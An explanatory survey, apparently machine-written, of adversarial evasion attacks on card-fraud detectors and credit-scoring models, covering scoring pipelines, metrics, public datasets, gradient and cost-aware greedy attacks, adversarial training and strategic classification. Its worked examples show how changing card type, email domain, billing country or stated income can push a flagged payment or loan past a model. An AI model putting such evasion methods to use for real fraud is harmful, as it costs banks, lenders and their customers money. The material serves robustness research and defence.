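# Adversarial changes to transactions and loan applications that evade fraud and credit models while staying plausible

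## How fraud and credit models score a record, and how they are attacked

Banks, card companies and lenders use statistical models to decide which payments to stop and which loan applicants to refuse. A fraud detector estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, and a credit-scoring model estimates how likely a borrower is to stop repaying (default). Both learn from past records with known outcomes. An attacker can cause either model to make a mistake by changing an amount, the time of a payment or a stated income until the score drops below the cut-off. Much of the early research on such attacks dealt with image classifiers, where changing the pixels too slightly for a person to see can change the predicted label. Attacks in finance face a constraint that image attacks mostly don't, since the payment system must still accept the changed payment and the lender must still be willing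 to process the changed application. Card fraud cost 33.41 billion US dollars worldwide in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for attacks on both kinds of model.

### From submitted fields to a decision

*Baseline feature transformation*, a chapter of the open online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, uses simulated payments. In one, customer 0 spends 54.72 at terminal 6569 at 08:51 on Monday 2 April 2018. These facts are the raw transaction, meaning what the payer submits, such as the amount, time, payee and device.

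The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes two steps that come before any model scores a payment. The terminal first checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, are applied next. A typical rule denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. Both steps take milliseconds, and the bank authorises payments that pass both.

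The system then computes the model's inputs. A weekend flag and a night flag, both 0 here, depend only on the date and time. Other inputs are aggregated features, which combine the new transaction with past ones. Customer 0 made three payments the day before, of 123.59, 77.34 and 46.51. The first was more than 24 hours ago, so the one-day window holds the other two and the new payment, with a mean of 59.52. The seven-day window holds all four, with a mean of 75.54. The handbook also includes the recent fraud rate at the terminal, shifted back by a week because investigators need time to confirm a fraud. A payer cannot enter any of these values directly and can change the averages only by making payments.

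Card records usually also carry a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the payee's line of business. Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes* lists 0742 for veterinary services. ISO (2023), the international standards body, defines the codes, but the firms that process payments for merchants can apply them differently. The card company assigns the code to the merchant (Cybersource, *merchantCategoryCode*), so a payer can change it only by buying from a different merchant.

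Such a code is a label, so the numerical order of codes 0742 and 0763 has no meaning. Modellers therefore often use one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. A loan term of either 36 or 60 months becomes two columns, (1, 0) or (0, 1). One-hot encoding makes tables grow quickly, and Zeng and colleagues, for example, start with 63 columns of loan data and end with 188.

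The model uses these columns to compute a fraud score, here a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alert when *p* exceeds a threshold. The threshold should be set by the costs of missed frauds and false alarms. If a missed fraud costs 95 and a false alarm costs 5, an alert is worthwhile when 95*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.05. This calculation requires well-calibrated probabilities and known costs, but the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* warns that there is no agreement on how to measure the cost of a fraud. A missed fraud may cost the bank the amount of the payment, or everything the thief goes on to spend.

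Banks arrange these stages in different orders. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail-bank process in which the model scores the payment first, a rule engine uses the score as one of its inputs, and an alert goes to the customer. Fraud specialists step in when the customer does not answer.

A loan application involves fewer stages. An applicant might ask for 10,000 dollars over 36 months to consolidate debts and state an income of 60,000 dollars. The lender adds the applicant's credit bureau record and sets an interest rate, say 12 per cent a year. The amount, rate and term determine the monthly instalment, which here is 332.14 dollars. The model uses all this information to estimate the probability of default, and the lender refuses the loan if that probability is too high. The applicant has some control over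 the amount, term, purpose and stated income but, as Zeng and colleagues point out, cannot edit the bureau's records or the lender's internal scores.

### Trees and neural networks

Much of this scoring uses tree ensembles. A decision tree passes a record through yes-or-no questions (is the amount above 200? was there another payment today?) and returns the number at the branch where the record ends up. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Widely used gradient boosting programs include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A neural network passes the same columns through layers of weighted sums, and a small change in an input generally changes the score slightly.

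Trees no longer have a general lead in accuracy. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees and ordinary neural networks with TabPFN, a pretrained network that reads a labelled table and predicts new rows without further training. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN, boosted trees came first on 31.6 per cent, ordinary neural networks on 33.9 per cent and TabPFN on 34.5 per cent. Trees did best where the features were skewed, as sums of money tend to be. In credit, pretrained models have moved ahead. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets and found the newest pretrained models strongest on average, with the largest gains where data or defaults were scarce.

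The older methods are still favoured because they are familiar, fast and easier to explain. Baesens and colleagues describe linear and logistic models as important references for regulators and industry, and boosting as the usual machine-learning benchmark. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) uses LightGBM for a fraud detector because it scores a payment in 1.2 milliseconds and because each input's contribution to a tree's score can be computed exactly. The paper estimates that LightGBM is 10 to 100 times faster than a neural network.

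The choice of model also affects the attacker. The best-known attacks on images work by following a slope, but a tree's score has no useful slope because it stays flat between cut points and jumps at them.

### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

Because fraud is rare, accuracy can rank a model that catches no fraud above one that catches most of it. Suppose 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A model that passes every payment catches none of the fraud but is 99.8 per cent accurate. A second model flags 50 payments, of which 15 are fraudulent. It misses 5 frauds and raises 35 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.6 per cent.

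Two other measures correct this problem. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision.

How far a bank can lower the alert threshold depends on how many payments its staff can check. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* puts the share that people can check by hand closer to 0.1 per cent than 1 per cent. In the example that is ten payments, so even a perfect ranking would show analysts only half the frauds. Some teams therefore measure precision among the day's top *k* alerts, a metric defined in the handbook's *Precision top-k metrics*. There is little public data on the analysts. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, models a team of six who take a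 median of six minutes per case, but the six minutes are an assumption because no public source was available.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, sums up a model over all thresholds. The usual estimate is average precision,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{i} P_i \,\Delta R_i .$$

The thresholds run from strictest to loosest, $P_i$ is the precision at threshold *i*, and $\Delta R_i$ is the recall gained since the previous threshold. If a model ranks ten payments and the two frauds come first and fourth, recall rises to 0.5 at precision 1 and then to 1 at precision 0.5, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A model that guesses at random has an average precision of about the fraud rate, which is 0.002 for the 10,000 payments.

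Many papers also report ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment. Random guessing scores 0.5 however rare fraud is, and the measure can make a detector look better than it is. In the handbook's simulated data, a decision tree of unlimited depth beats a tree of depth two on ROC-AUC, 0.788 to 0.763, but does much worse on average precision, 0.309 to 0.496. On real payments, the IEEE-CIS card data, XGBoost reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.948 but a PR-AUC of 0.696 in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026). At the chosen threshold it catches 83 per cent of the frauds, and about five of every seven alerts are false.

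### What counts as evasion

An evasion attack changes an input to an already trained model so that the model misclassifies it. If the attack succeeds, the changed input is called an adversarial example. A thief who splits one large purchase into smaller ones to keep the score down is attempting evasion, as is a loan applicant who overstates income. The definition also covers an applicant who legally asks for a little less money because a smaller loan will pass.

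Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) consider it the smaller danger for payments, because outsiders seldom have access to the training data and even a group of fraudsters would struggle to add enough transactions to matter, given how many a bank handles every day. But they note that frequent retraining gives recent payments extra weight, which could make poisoning easier.

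Most card fraud needs neither technique. Someone with a stolen card number often has time to simply spend as much as possible before anybody notices. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) examines a real system in which only 1 per cent of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30 per cent within a day. If the detector passes such a payment, that is an ordinary miss, already counted in its recall. The damage from evasion is the further loss when fraudsters shape payments with the model in mind.

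### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and all its weights. A black-box attacker knows neither and can only submit records and see the model's output, which may be a score or just a yes or no. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses but not how it weighs them. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also divides evasion attacks into white-box and black-box.

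Labels such as "black-box" are used loosely. Lunghi and colleagues describe a 2020 study of banking fraud by Michele Carminati and others in which even the black-box attacker knows the card's past transactions and has a dataset similar to the bank's. Few outsiders will ever have white-box access to a bank's detector, but defenders still test against it because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker should withstand a less informed one.

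An attacker without access to the target model can still attack it by training a surrogate, an imitation of the target, on the target's answers to earlier submissions or on similar data. Because the attacker has full knowledge of the surrogate, they can search for a record that it passes and submit that record to the real system. The method depends on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another trained for the same task. Lunghi and colleagues argue that imitation is harder in fraud detection than it is for images. Each trial payment needs a card, and the detector evaluates every card against its own history. An accepted payment also proves little, since an investigator may still block the card later.

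### The formulation borrowed from images

Research on images gave the field its standard statement of the problem. Let *x* be the record as a list of numbers, *y* its true label, *f* the model and *L* the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

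The allowed records form an $L_p$ ball of radius ε around *x*, where ε is the perturbation budget and *p* determines how the size of a change is measured. $L_\infty$ measures the largest change to any single feature, $L_2$ the straight-line distance, $L_1$ the sum of the absolute changes, and $L_0$ the number of features changed.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, applies the two classic gradient methods to credit data:

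- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every feature once by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss: $x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the record back inside the ball.

A hypothetical lender computes a risk score of 0.9 × amount − 0.6 × income − 0.5, with both inputs measured in standard deviations from the average, and refuses anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with amount 0.7 and income 0.1 scores 0.07 and is refused. FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowers the amount to 0.6 and raises the income to 0.2, which reduces the score to −0.08, so the lender approves the loan. If one standard deviation is $8,000 for the loan amount and $40,000 for income, the applicant has requested $800 less and claimed $4,000 more income.

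Small perturbation budgets also degrade model performance on realistic data. Baviskar trained a modest neural network to predict default, and FGSM with ε = 0.05 cut its ROC-AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. But this kind of budget suits finance poorly because it ignores what a change costs and whether the applicant could make it.

### The public datasets

Banks rarely publish their records, so most experiments use the same few datasets. The sizes and rates for the first four datasets below come from Zeng and colleagues.

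- CCFD holds 284,807 card payments, 0.17 per cent of them fraudulent, and most of its columns are anonymous mixtures of the original fields.
- IEEE-CIS holds 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5 per cent of them fraudulent, with readable fields such as the amount and card type beside many opaque ones.
- Sparkov holds about 1.3 million simulated card payments, 0.6 per cent of them fraudulent, with readable fields throughout, among them the amount, the purchase category and the merchant's location.
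- LCLD holds about 1.3 million loans from the American platform Lending Club, a fifth of which ended in default, and its fields are readable and closely tied to one another.
- HomeCredit holds loan applications with readable fields for income, loan size and repayments, alongside a few unexplained outside scores.

Researchers can only test the plausibility of fields they can read. Nobody can tell whether a changed CCFD column still describes a possible payment, so Zeng and colleagues write no rules for that dataset and use it as a control. On IEEE-CIS, they can require a positive amount and exactly one card type. Sparkov allows similar checks, plus sensible ranges for amounts and places. LCLD allows the most demanding checks, because the instalment must be consistent with the amount, rate and term, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

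## Distance, cost and profit as limits on the attacker

Researchers who study attacks on images limit perturbations to a small distance because it is a fair proxy for a change that nobody notices. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that this proxy doesn't work for tabular data and that money is a better limit. In their view, a fraudster will change any field they can afford to change and will stop when the fraud is no longer profitable.

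### The argument against imperceptibility

Kireev and colleagues start with a fraud detector that reads only two fields, the transaction amount and the device. In their example, the amount is $200 and the device is an Android phone. Their first premise is that "imperceptible" has no clear meaning for changes to such a record. A change from $200 to $201 might count as imperceptible, but it is unclear at what amount the change would become perceptible. The device is harder still, because there is no intermediate value between Android and iPhone.

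They then point out that an obvious change can still work. If a fraudster raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 and the detector passes the payment, the bank loses $2,000, and a test that allows only tiny changes would miss that attack. They also note that image attacks usually count every misread picture as one success, whereas a fraudulent payment of $2,000 is worth far more to the thief than one of $200. They conclude that a test should limit what the attacker spends and take account of what each success earns.

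The standard distances don't measure how much a change alters the meaning of a record. After one-hot encoding, a switch from Android to iPhone changes two columns by 1 each, which gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 1.41. A switch from Android to any other device gives the same distances. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, points out that changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed alters a single field, the smallest possible L0 change, but makes the applicant a much worse risk. Even so, 34 of the 53 studies used an Lp norm as an attack objective, and *TabAttackBench* (2025) still rates attacks on tables by imperceptibility as well as success.

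Researchers have defined what makes a change to a payment noticeable. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação et al., 2021) studies fraud systems in which staff inspect risky payments by hand. It defines an attack as imperceptible if it passes the whole check unnoticed, and gives more weight to changes in fields that investigators often look at. Under that definition, whether anyone would notice $201 in place of $200 depends on how closely the bank's analysts check amounts.

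Cartella and colleagues give a reason why visible changes can expose an attack. A payment that gets past the model may still have to get past an analyst or an anomaly detector, which flags unusual records without relying on fraud labels. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that changed records stand out as anomalies when they break the patterns in a dataset, and that FGSM produced visible outliers of this kind on a public income dataset.

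The reply is a good one, but it supports a different kind of closeness from the one Lp distances measure, which is closeness to the original record. The bank never sees the payment the fraudster first had in mind, so no analyst can notice that the amount went up from $200 to $2,000. The analyst compares the $2,000 payment with the customer's other payments, and it may look normal for someone who often buys flights. The attacker therefore needs a plausible record, one that obeys the validity rules, differs from the original only in fields the attacker controls, and looks ordinary to an analyst or an anomaly detector.

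Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's gain to account for the risk of detection. If analysts stop 30 per cent of a certain kind of $200 fraud, each attempt is worth $140 on average. This is sensible, but they left it out of their experiments, and an attacker would have trouble estimating the detection rate. So an attack can succeed without staying close to the original record, but a defender still has to care how the final record looks.

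The premise about value is hard to dispute in finance, but few researchers have acted on it. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out a 2020 study of an attack on credit scoring for measuring success by the money the bank lost.

### Whether the true label must survive

Definitions of an adversarial example commonly require the changed input to keep its true label, so an altered picture of a panda must still show a panda. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement. They argue that an attacker who can reach their goal with a record they can submit and afford is a threat, even if the record's true label has changed.

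The requirement that a change preserve the true label hardly matters for card fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent on any device and at any amount. It matters more for loans, because a change can alter the applicant's actual risk. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns $40,000, then approves the loan after the applicant takes a second job that raises their income to $55,000. If the extra income really makes default unlikely, the approval is correct, but a test that ignores the true label would count it as a successful attack. An applicant who falsely states an income of $55,000 is as risky as before, yet the model receives the same record in both cases. Only 6 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed explicitly considered whether a change preserves the record's meaning.

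### Limiting cost, then requiring a profit

Let *c*(*x*, *x′*) be the price of turning record *x* into record *x′*, which is zero only if nothing changes. A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget ε for every record and solves

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x') \neq y\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,x') \le \epsilon .$$

The set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains the feasible records that the attacker can reach from *x*. A feasible record satisfies every explicit validity rule and differs from the original only in mutable features, the fields whose values the attacker can change directly or indirectly. The model's decision is $\hat{y}(x')$, the starting record's label is *y*, and the bracket equals 1 when $\hat{y}(x')$ differs from *y* and 0 otherwise. All successful records within the budget count equally, however much of the budget they use.

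Unlike a plain distance, a price for each change works as easily for categories as for numbers, and it can be higher for raising a figure than for lowering it. Prices also add up across fields, whereas under an L∞ limit, changing ten fields by the full allowance counts the same as changing one.

A cost limit still treats a $28 fraud and a $267 fraud alike. The utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain *g*(*x′*), the money a successful record brings in, and goes ahead only if the profit reaches a margin τ:

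$$g(x') - c(x,x') \ge \tau .$$

In their conference slides, Kireev and colleagues price three changes to a flagged $267 payment: a different card type ($20), email domain ($0.50) and billing country ($14). The changes cost $34.50 in total, so the attacker makes a profit of $232.50 if the payment passes. On a $28 payment, the same changes would lose the attacker $6.50. A cost limit of $35 allows both attacks, while a requirement to break even (τ = 0) rules out the smaller one.

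If the changes don't affect the gain, the profit condition becomes *c* ≤ *g* − τ. The utility-bounded attacker is then a cost-bounded attacker with a separate budget for each record. With τ at $50, the $267 payment gets a budget of $217 and the $28 payment gets none.

A defender seldom knows how much an attacker pays for each change, but a lower bound is enough. A model that withstands attackers who pay $5 for a change will also withstand attackers who pay $8. Overestimating the price is dangerous because real attackers may be able to afford changes that the defender assumed were too expensive.

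### The greedy search

The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of fields, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Kireev and colleagues treat the feasible records as points in a graph, link any two that differ in one field, and weight each link by the cost of that change. They restrict continuous fields such as income to a grid of values. A coarser grid makes the search faster, but the search may miss a cheaper attack between grid points.

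From its current record *v*, the search obtains the model's score for each affordable neighbour *t* and moves to the one with the largest value of

$$\frac{p(v) - p(t)}{c(v,t)} ,$$

where *p* is the fraud score. In other words, it picks the largest fall in the fraud score per dollar, and it stops when the model passes the record. The method needs no slope, so it works on tree ensembles. It does need scores, however, and an attacker who sees only approvals and refusals can't compute the ratio.

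In an invented example, a detector's score is a simple sum. A payment scores 0.80, the threshold is 0.50, and the attacker can make three changes.

| Change | Fall in fraud score | Price | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | $0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | $5.00 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.35 | $20.00 | 0.0175 |

Greedy search takes A first, then B, which brings the score to 0.55. The detector still flags the payment, so the search adds C, which lowers the score to 0.20 and brings the total cost to $25.20. The cheapest attack uses C alone, which evades the detector with a score of 0.45 and costs $20. If the payment is worth $22, the greedy attack loses $3.20 and the cheapest attack earns $2.

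A search that must break even has a budget of $22 here. After paying for A and B, it has $16.80 left, which is too little for C, so it reports failure. A tester who took this failure as proof that the payment was safe would be wrong. In this case, the tester could find the $20 attack by running the search without a budget and then undoing the unnecessary changes.

Kireev and colleagues compared their greedy search with uniform-cost search, which examines records in order of total price and so finds the cheapest successful one. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, the records found by greedy search cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all the models they tested, the mean was 1.80 times the minimum and the median exactly 1, but a few records cost more than 100 times the minimum. Keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one changed the success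 rate by less than a percentage point at budgets of $10 and $30. They also adapted PGD to use prices, but on TabNet greedy search succeeded more often and at lower cost.

### Results on payments and loans

On the IEEE-CIS dataset, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change three features. They set the cost of changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the card type at $20, and counted the transaction amount as the attacker's gain. They attacked logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet models.

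Averaged over the three models, an attacker with a $10 budget succeeded on 45 per cent of the records that the model had classified correctly, and one with $30 succeeded on 57 per cent. A new card type costs $20, so the attacker with $10 could change only the device and the email domain, which together cost at most 30 cents. The 45 per cent figure would therefore be the same even if those two prices were thirty times higher. The 68 per cent reported for an unlimited budget is harder to explain, because all three changes together cost at most $20.30, which a $30 budget should already cover.

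Results varied widely between models. Attackers could alter nearly every record to fool TabNet, with an average profit of about $125 per successful example. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62 per cent accurate before the attack.

The $125 mostly reflects the size of the payments, since the changes cost so little. The calculation assumes that the fraudster keeps the full amount, pays nothing for failed attempts and loses nothing to investigators who later block the card. The models also flag payments as fraud at a score of 0.5. Banks often set the threshold much lower, so an attacker would need a larger fall in the score. The data must hold roughly equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, because on the original mix a model that passed every payment would be 96.5 per cent accurate, well above any of these models.

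The attacker has much more freedom in the HomeCredit experiment and can change 28 of the 33 loan-application features. Changing the hour or weekday of the application is assumed to cost $0.10, car ownership $100 and education level $1,000, while each extra dollar of income costs a dollar. Raising an outside credit score costs $10,000 each time its distance from the maximum is halved, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. The gain is the whole loan, as if the borrower repaid none of it. Successful attacks had an average profit of between $400,000 and $600,000.

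That range reflects the size of the loans more than the weakness of the models, since the cost-bounded attackers never spent more than $10,000. The choice of mutable features also favors the attacker, because it includes credit scores that outside agencies supply.

Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent, which affects all of these results. A real change of device would normally alter the browser and operating-system data too, so an attacker who changed only the device could produce a record that contradicts itself. The independence assumption probably matters more than the exact prices on IEEE-CIS.

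The main tests also hold the gain constant, so the attacker can't change the amount. This excludes the attack that motivated the argument, raising the amount from $200 to $2,000. Another experiment allows this change and gives similar results against undefended models, but it assumes that each extra dollar of payment costs the attacker a dollar. A larger fraud is then no more profitable than a smaller one, and the attacker would change the amount only to lower the score. The experiment doesn't test a thief who can charge more to a stolen card at no extra cost.

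Another drawback of setting prices by hand is that somebody has to do it for every field of every new dataset, as Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaFA*. They agree that cost matters, but their system uses two automatic substitutes for prices, the largest change relative to a feature's range and the number of features changed. Keeping both small is meant to make an attack both cheap and inconspicuous. However, these substitutes can be far from the real prices. On IEEE-CIS, a new device and a new card each count as one changed feature, although Kireev and colleagues price the card at 200 times the device.

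### Training against a budget or against a profit

The simplest defence is to remove every feature that the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues do this as a baseline, setting those columns to zero in both training and testing. Under their assumptions, attackers can't fool such a model, so any other defence must at least be more accurate to be worth using. Average accuracy falls from 75.5 to 68.5 per cent on IEEE-CIS and from 68.0 to 55.6 per cent on HomeCredit, where random guessing would score 50 per cent. On a third dataset, of Twitter bots, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, and they saw no room for a better defence there.

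One defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on altered records with their correct labels. Greedy search takes 1 to 10 seconds per record, which is too slow for a training run that needs thousands of them. A faster method lets categories take fractional values, so that a card can be half Visa and half MasterCard, and sets the cost of each change at or below its real cost. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can search this larger set of records quickly. The model trains on some impossible records as a result, but the set still includes every altered record the attacker can afford.

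Cost-bounded training gives every record the same attack budget. Utility-bounded training gives each record a budget of *g* − τ, or zero if that is negative, so large payments and loans get the most protection. A smaller τ means a stronger defence.

Each kind of training worked well on IEEE-CIS against the attacker it was designed for. After cost-bounded training, attackers made a substantial profit only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. After utility-bounded training, they succeeded only if they accepted a profit smaller than the τ used in training. On HomeCredit, utility-bounded training with τ at $1 million reduced attack success by 40 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

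The two methods differ more when the defender has misjudged the attacker. Utility-bounded training also made models more robust to cost-bounded attacks. Cost-bounded training was less dependable against attackers who seek a profit. It helped on IEEE-CIS, but with a $30 budget it reduced accuracy so much that removing the mutable features was better. On HomeCredit it helped little, and training with a $4,000 budget left the attacker with more profit than having no defense.

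A likely reason is that $4,000 is small compared with these loans. It pays for less than half of one step in the outside credit score, while somebody who stands to gain $500,000 can buy many steps. But the profit measure may exaggerate the harm because it averages only over successful attacks. If training blocks attacks on small loans and leaves large loans exposed, the average rises even as the total loss falls, so a lender would want to see the total as well.

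At the same accuracy, utility-bounded training consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit, and neither method was clearly better against cost-bounded attackers. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend utility-bounded training when the defender doesn't know the attacker's aim. The recommendation is weaker if the attacker can also change the amount. In that experiment, utility-bounded training was still better than having no defence, but some models trained with a large τ were more robust than models trained with a small τ.

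### Twenty years of costly evasion

Researchers modelled attackers who pay for each change before they studied adversarial images. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who pays a set price to change each feature. The adversary looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the cheapest version of a message that gets through, and uses it only if it costs less than the message will earn. This is essentially the utility-bounded attack with a margin of zero.

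Dalvi and colleagues study a naive Bayes filter, which adds up a contribution from each feature, much as the invented detector does with changes A, B and C. They show that finding the cheapest set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited weight. But rounding the contributions to fixed steps allows dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and builds the larger answer from them. With steps of 0.05 in the invented example, the attacker must lower the score by six steps, and dynamic programming would find the $20 attack that greedy search misses.

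One test of the idea used messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The adversary gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost 1 unit for each word added. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 afterwards. A filter designed for the attack missed 93 and blocked no genuine mail. This recovery depends on each side knowing the other's costs exactly. When both sides adapted over many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, because words that spammers had overused became signs of spam, fell out of use and then became useful to spammers again.

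*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) still assigned each feature a cost per unit of change, but no longer assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely replaced costs with mathematical distances after the discovery of adversarial examples in image models.

### Applicants who respond to the rules

Some people change their records to suit a scoring rule without committing fraud. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call this gaming and define it as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Their model has two players. The Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant then changes the record *x* to

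$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; f(x') - c(x,x') .$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected applicant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) applies the same rule to loan applicants, with repayment as the label.

The arithmetic closely matches that of a utility-bounded attack with a gain of 2 and a margin of zero, but the Jury's purpose is to classify people correctly by their original features, and both sides benefit when a good borrower gets a loan. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true credit score is above 60. Applicants can raise their score for $100 a point, and the loan is worth $1,000 to them, so the lender can set the cut-off at 70. Someone at 62 spends $800 and gets the loan, while someone at 58 would have to spend $1,200 and gives up.

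The lender's decisions are now correct, but the applicant at 62 has paid $800 to qualify for a loan they already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the expected cost to people who deserve acceptance the social burden, and shows that it can rise as an institution protects itself against gaming. The paper notes that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to improve their scores. Treating every strategic change as an attack ignores this cost.

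Raising the cut-off works in the example because the cost depends in a simple way on only the start and end scores. Such a cost is separable, meaning that it equals a value for the new record minus a value for the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for separable costs, but prove that for general costs even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time method can find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small adjustment improves, unless the complexity classes P and PLS, which are thought to be different, are the same.

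Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret to discourage gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider this a fragile defence because details leak and outsiders can infer the rules from the lenders' decisions.

The classical model also assumes that changing a record doesn't change the person's true label. Kireev and colleagues don't require the label to stay the same, but neither approach distinguishes an applicant who takes a second job from one who invents one. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) lets some changes improve the true outcome as well as the score. Under that model, a lender may have good reason to reward a feature that applicants can easily change, such as the share of their available credit they use, if changing it makes them more likely to repay.

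## The rules a changed record must satisfy

The formulas in the last section let an attacker pick any record from a feasible set $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and the experiments treated the fields as independent. In real payments and loan applications the fields depend on one another, so a tester has to specify which combinations a bank or lender would accept. Rules that are too loose produce many records that the system would reject, while rules that are too strict cause the test to miss attacks that would work, which is usually the worse error for a defender.

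### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Payment | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Range and type | The amount is above zero | The number of open accounts is a whole number |
| Valid categories | Exactly one card-type column holds a 1 | Exactly one of the columns for 36 and 60 months holds a 1 |
| Mutability | The payer can choose the merchant but can't edit the bank's risk scores | The applicant can choose the loan's purpose but can't edit the credit bureau's record |
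| Relations between fields | A payment on a Saturday has a weekend flag of 1 | The amount, rate and term fix the instalment |

Range rules need limits, and for many fields nobody has set any. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) used the smallest and largest training values as limits for each of the 47 features in their version of the LCLD loan data, 94 limits in all. This is convenient, but the limits can be too tight or too loose. If the highest income in the data is $900,000, an applicant who states $950,000 counts as impossible, although the lender's form would accept the figure. If a clerk typed an extra zero in that record, the limit becomes $9 million and excludes almost nobody.

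Category rules matter because many attacks treat every column as a continuous number, which can produce a card that is 60 per cent Visa and 40 per cent Mastercard. Zeng and colleagues repair such a record by putting a 1 in the column with the largest value and a 0 in the others. This repair can cancel the attack. With their usual budget of 0.1 per column, a Visa card at (1, 0) can move only as far as (0.9, 0.1), which the repair turns back into a Visa card.

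Whether an attacker can change a field depends on who supplies it. Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 of the 47 loan features as immutable because Lending Club controls them. Some fields can move in only one direction. A borrower can raise the total number of accounts by opening one but can't erase an old one, and a payer can add to the day's payments but can't undo those already made. Other fields change indirectly. The applicant doesn't enter the instalment, but asking for a smaller loan lowers it, so a test that froze the instalment would rule out any change to the loan amount. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the changes the attacker makes directly, then recalculating the instalment.

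A model can be vulnerable even if an attacker can change only a few of its features. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2020), attacks succeeded about half the time when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features.

Researchers most often leave out the rules about relations between fields. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 38 enforced ranges, types or valid categories, 33 restricted which fields could change, 28 enforced relations between fields, and only 13 did all three.

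### From a rule to a penalty

Simonetto and colleagues wrote a small language for stating such rules. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

$$R \;\to\; E \bowtie E' \;\mid\; f \text{ in a list of } E\text{s} \;\mid\; R \text{ and } R' \;\mid\; R \text{ or } R'$$

$$E \;\to\; c \;\mid\; x_i \;\mid\; f \;\mid\; E \circ E'$$

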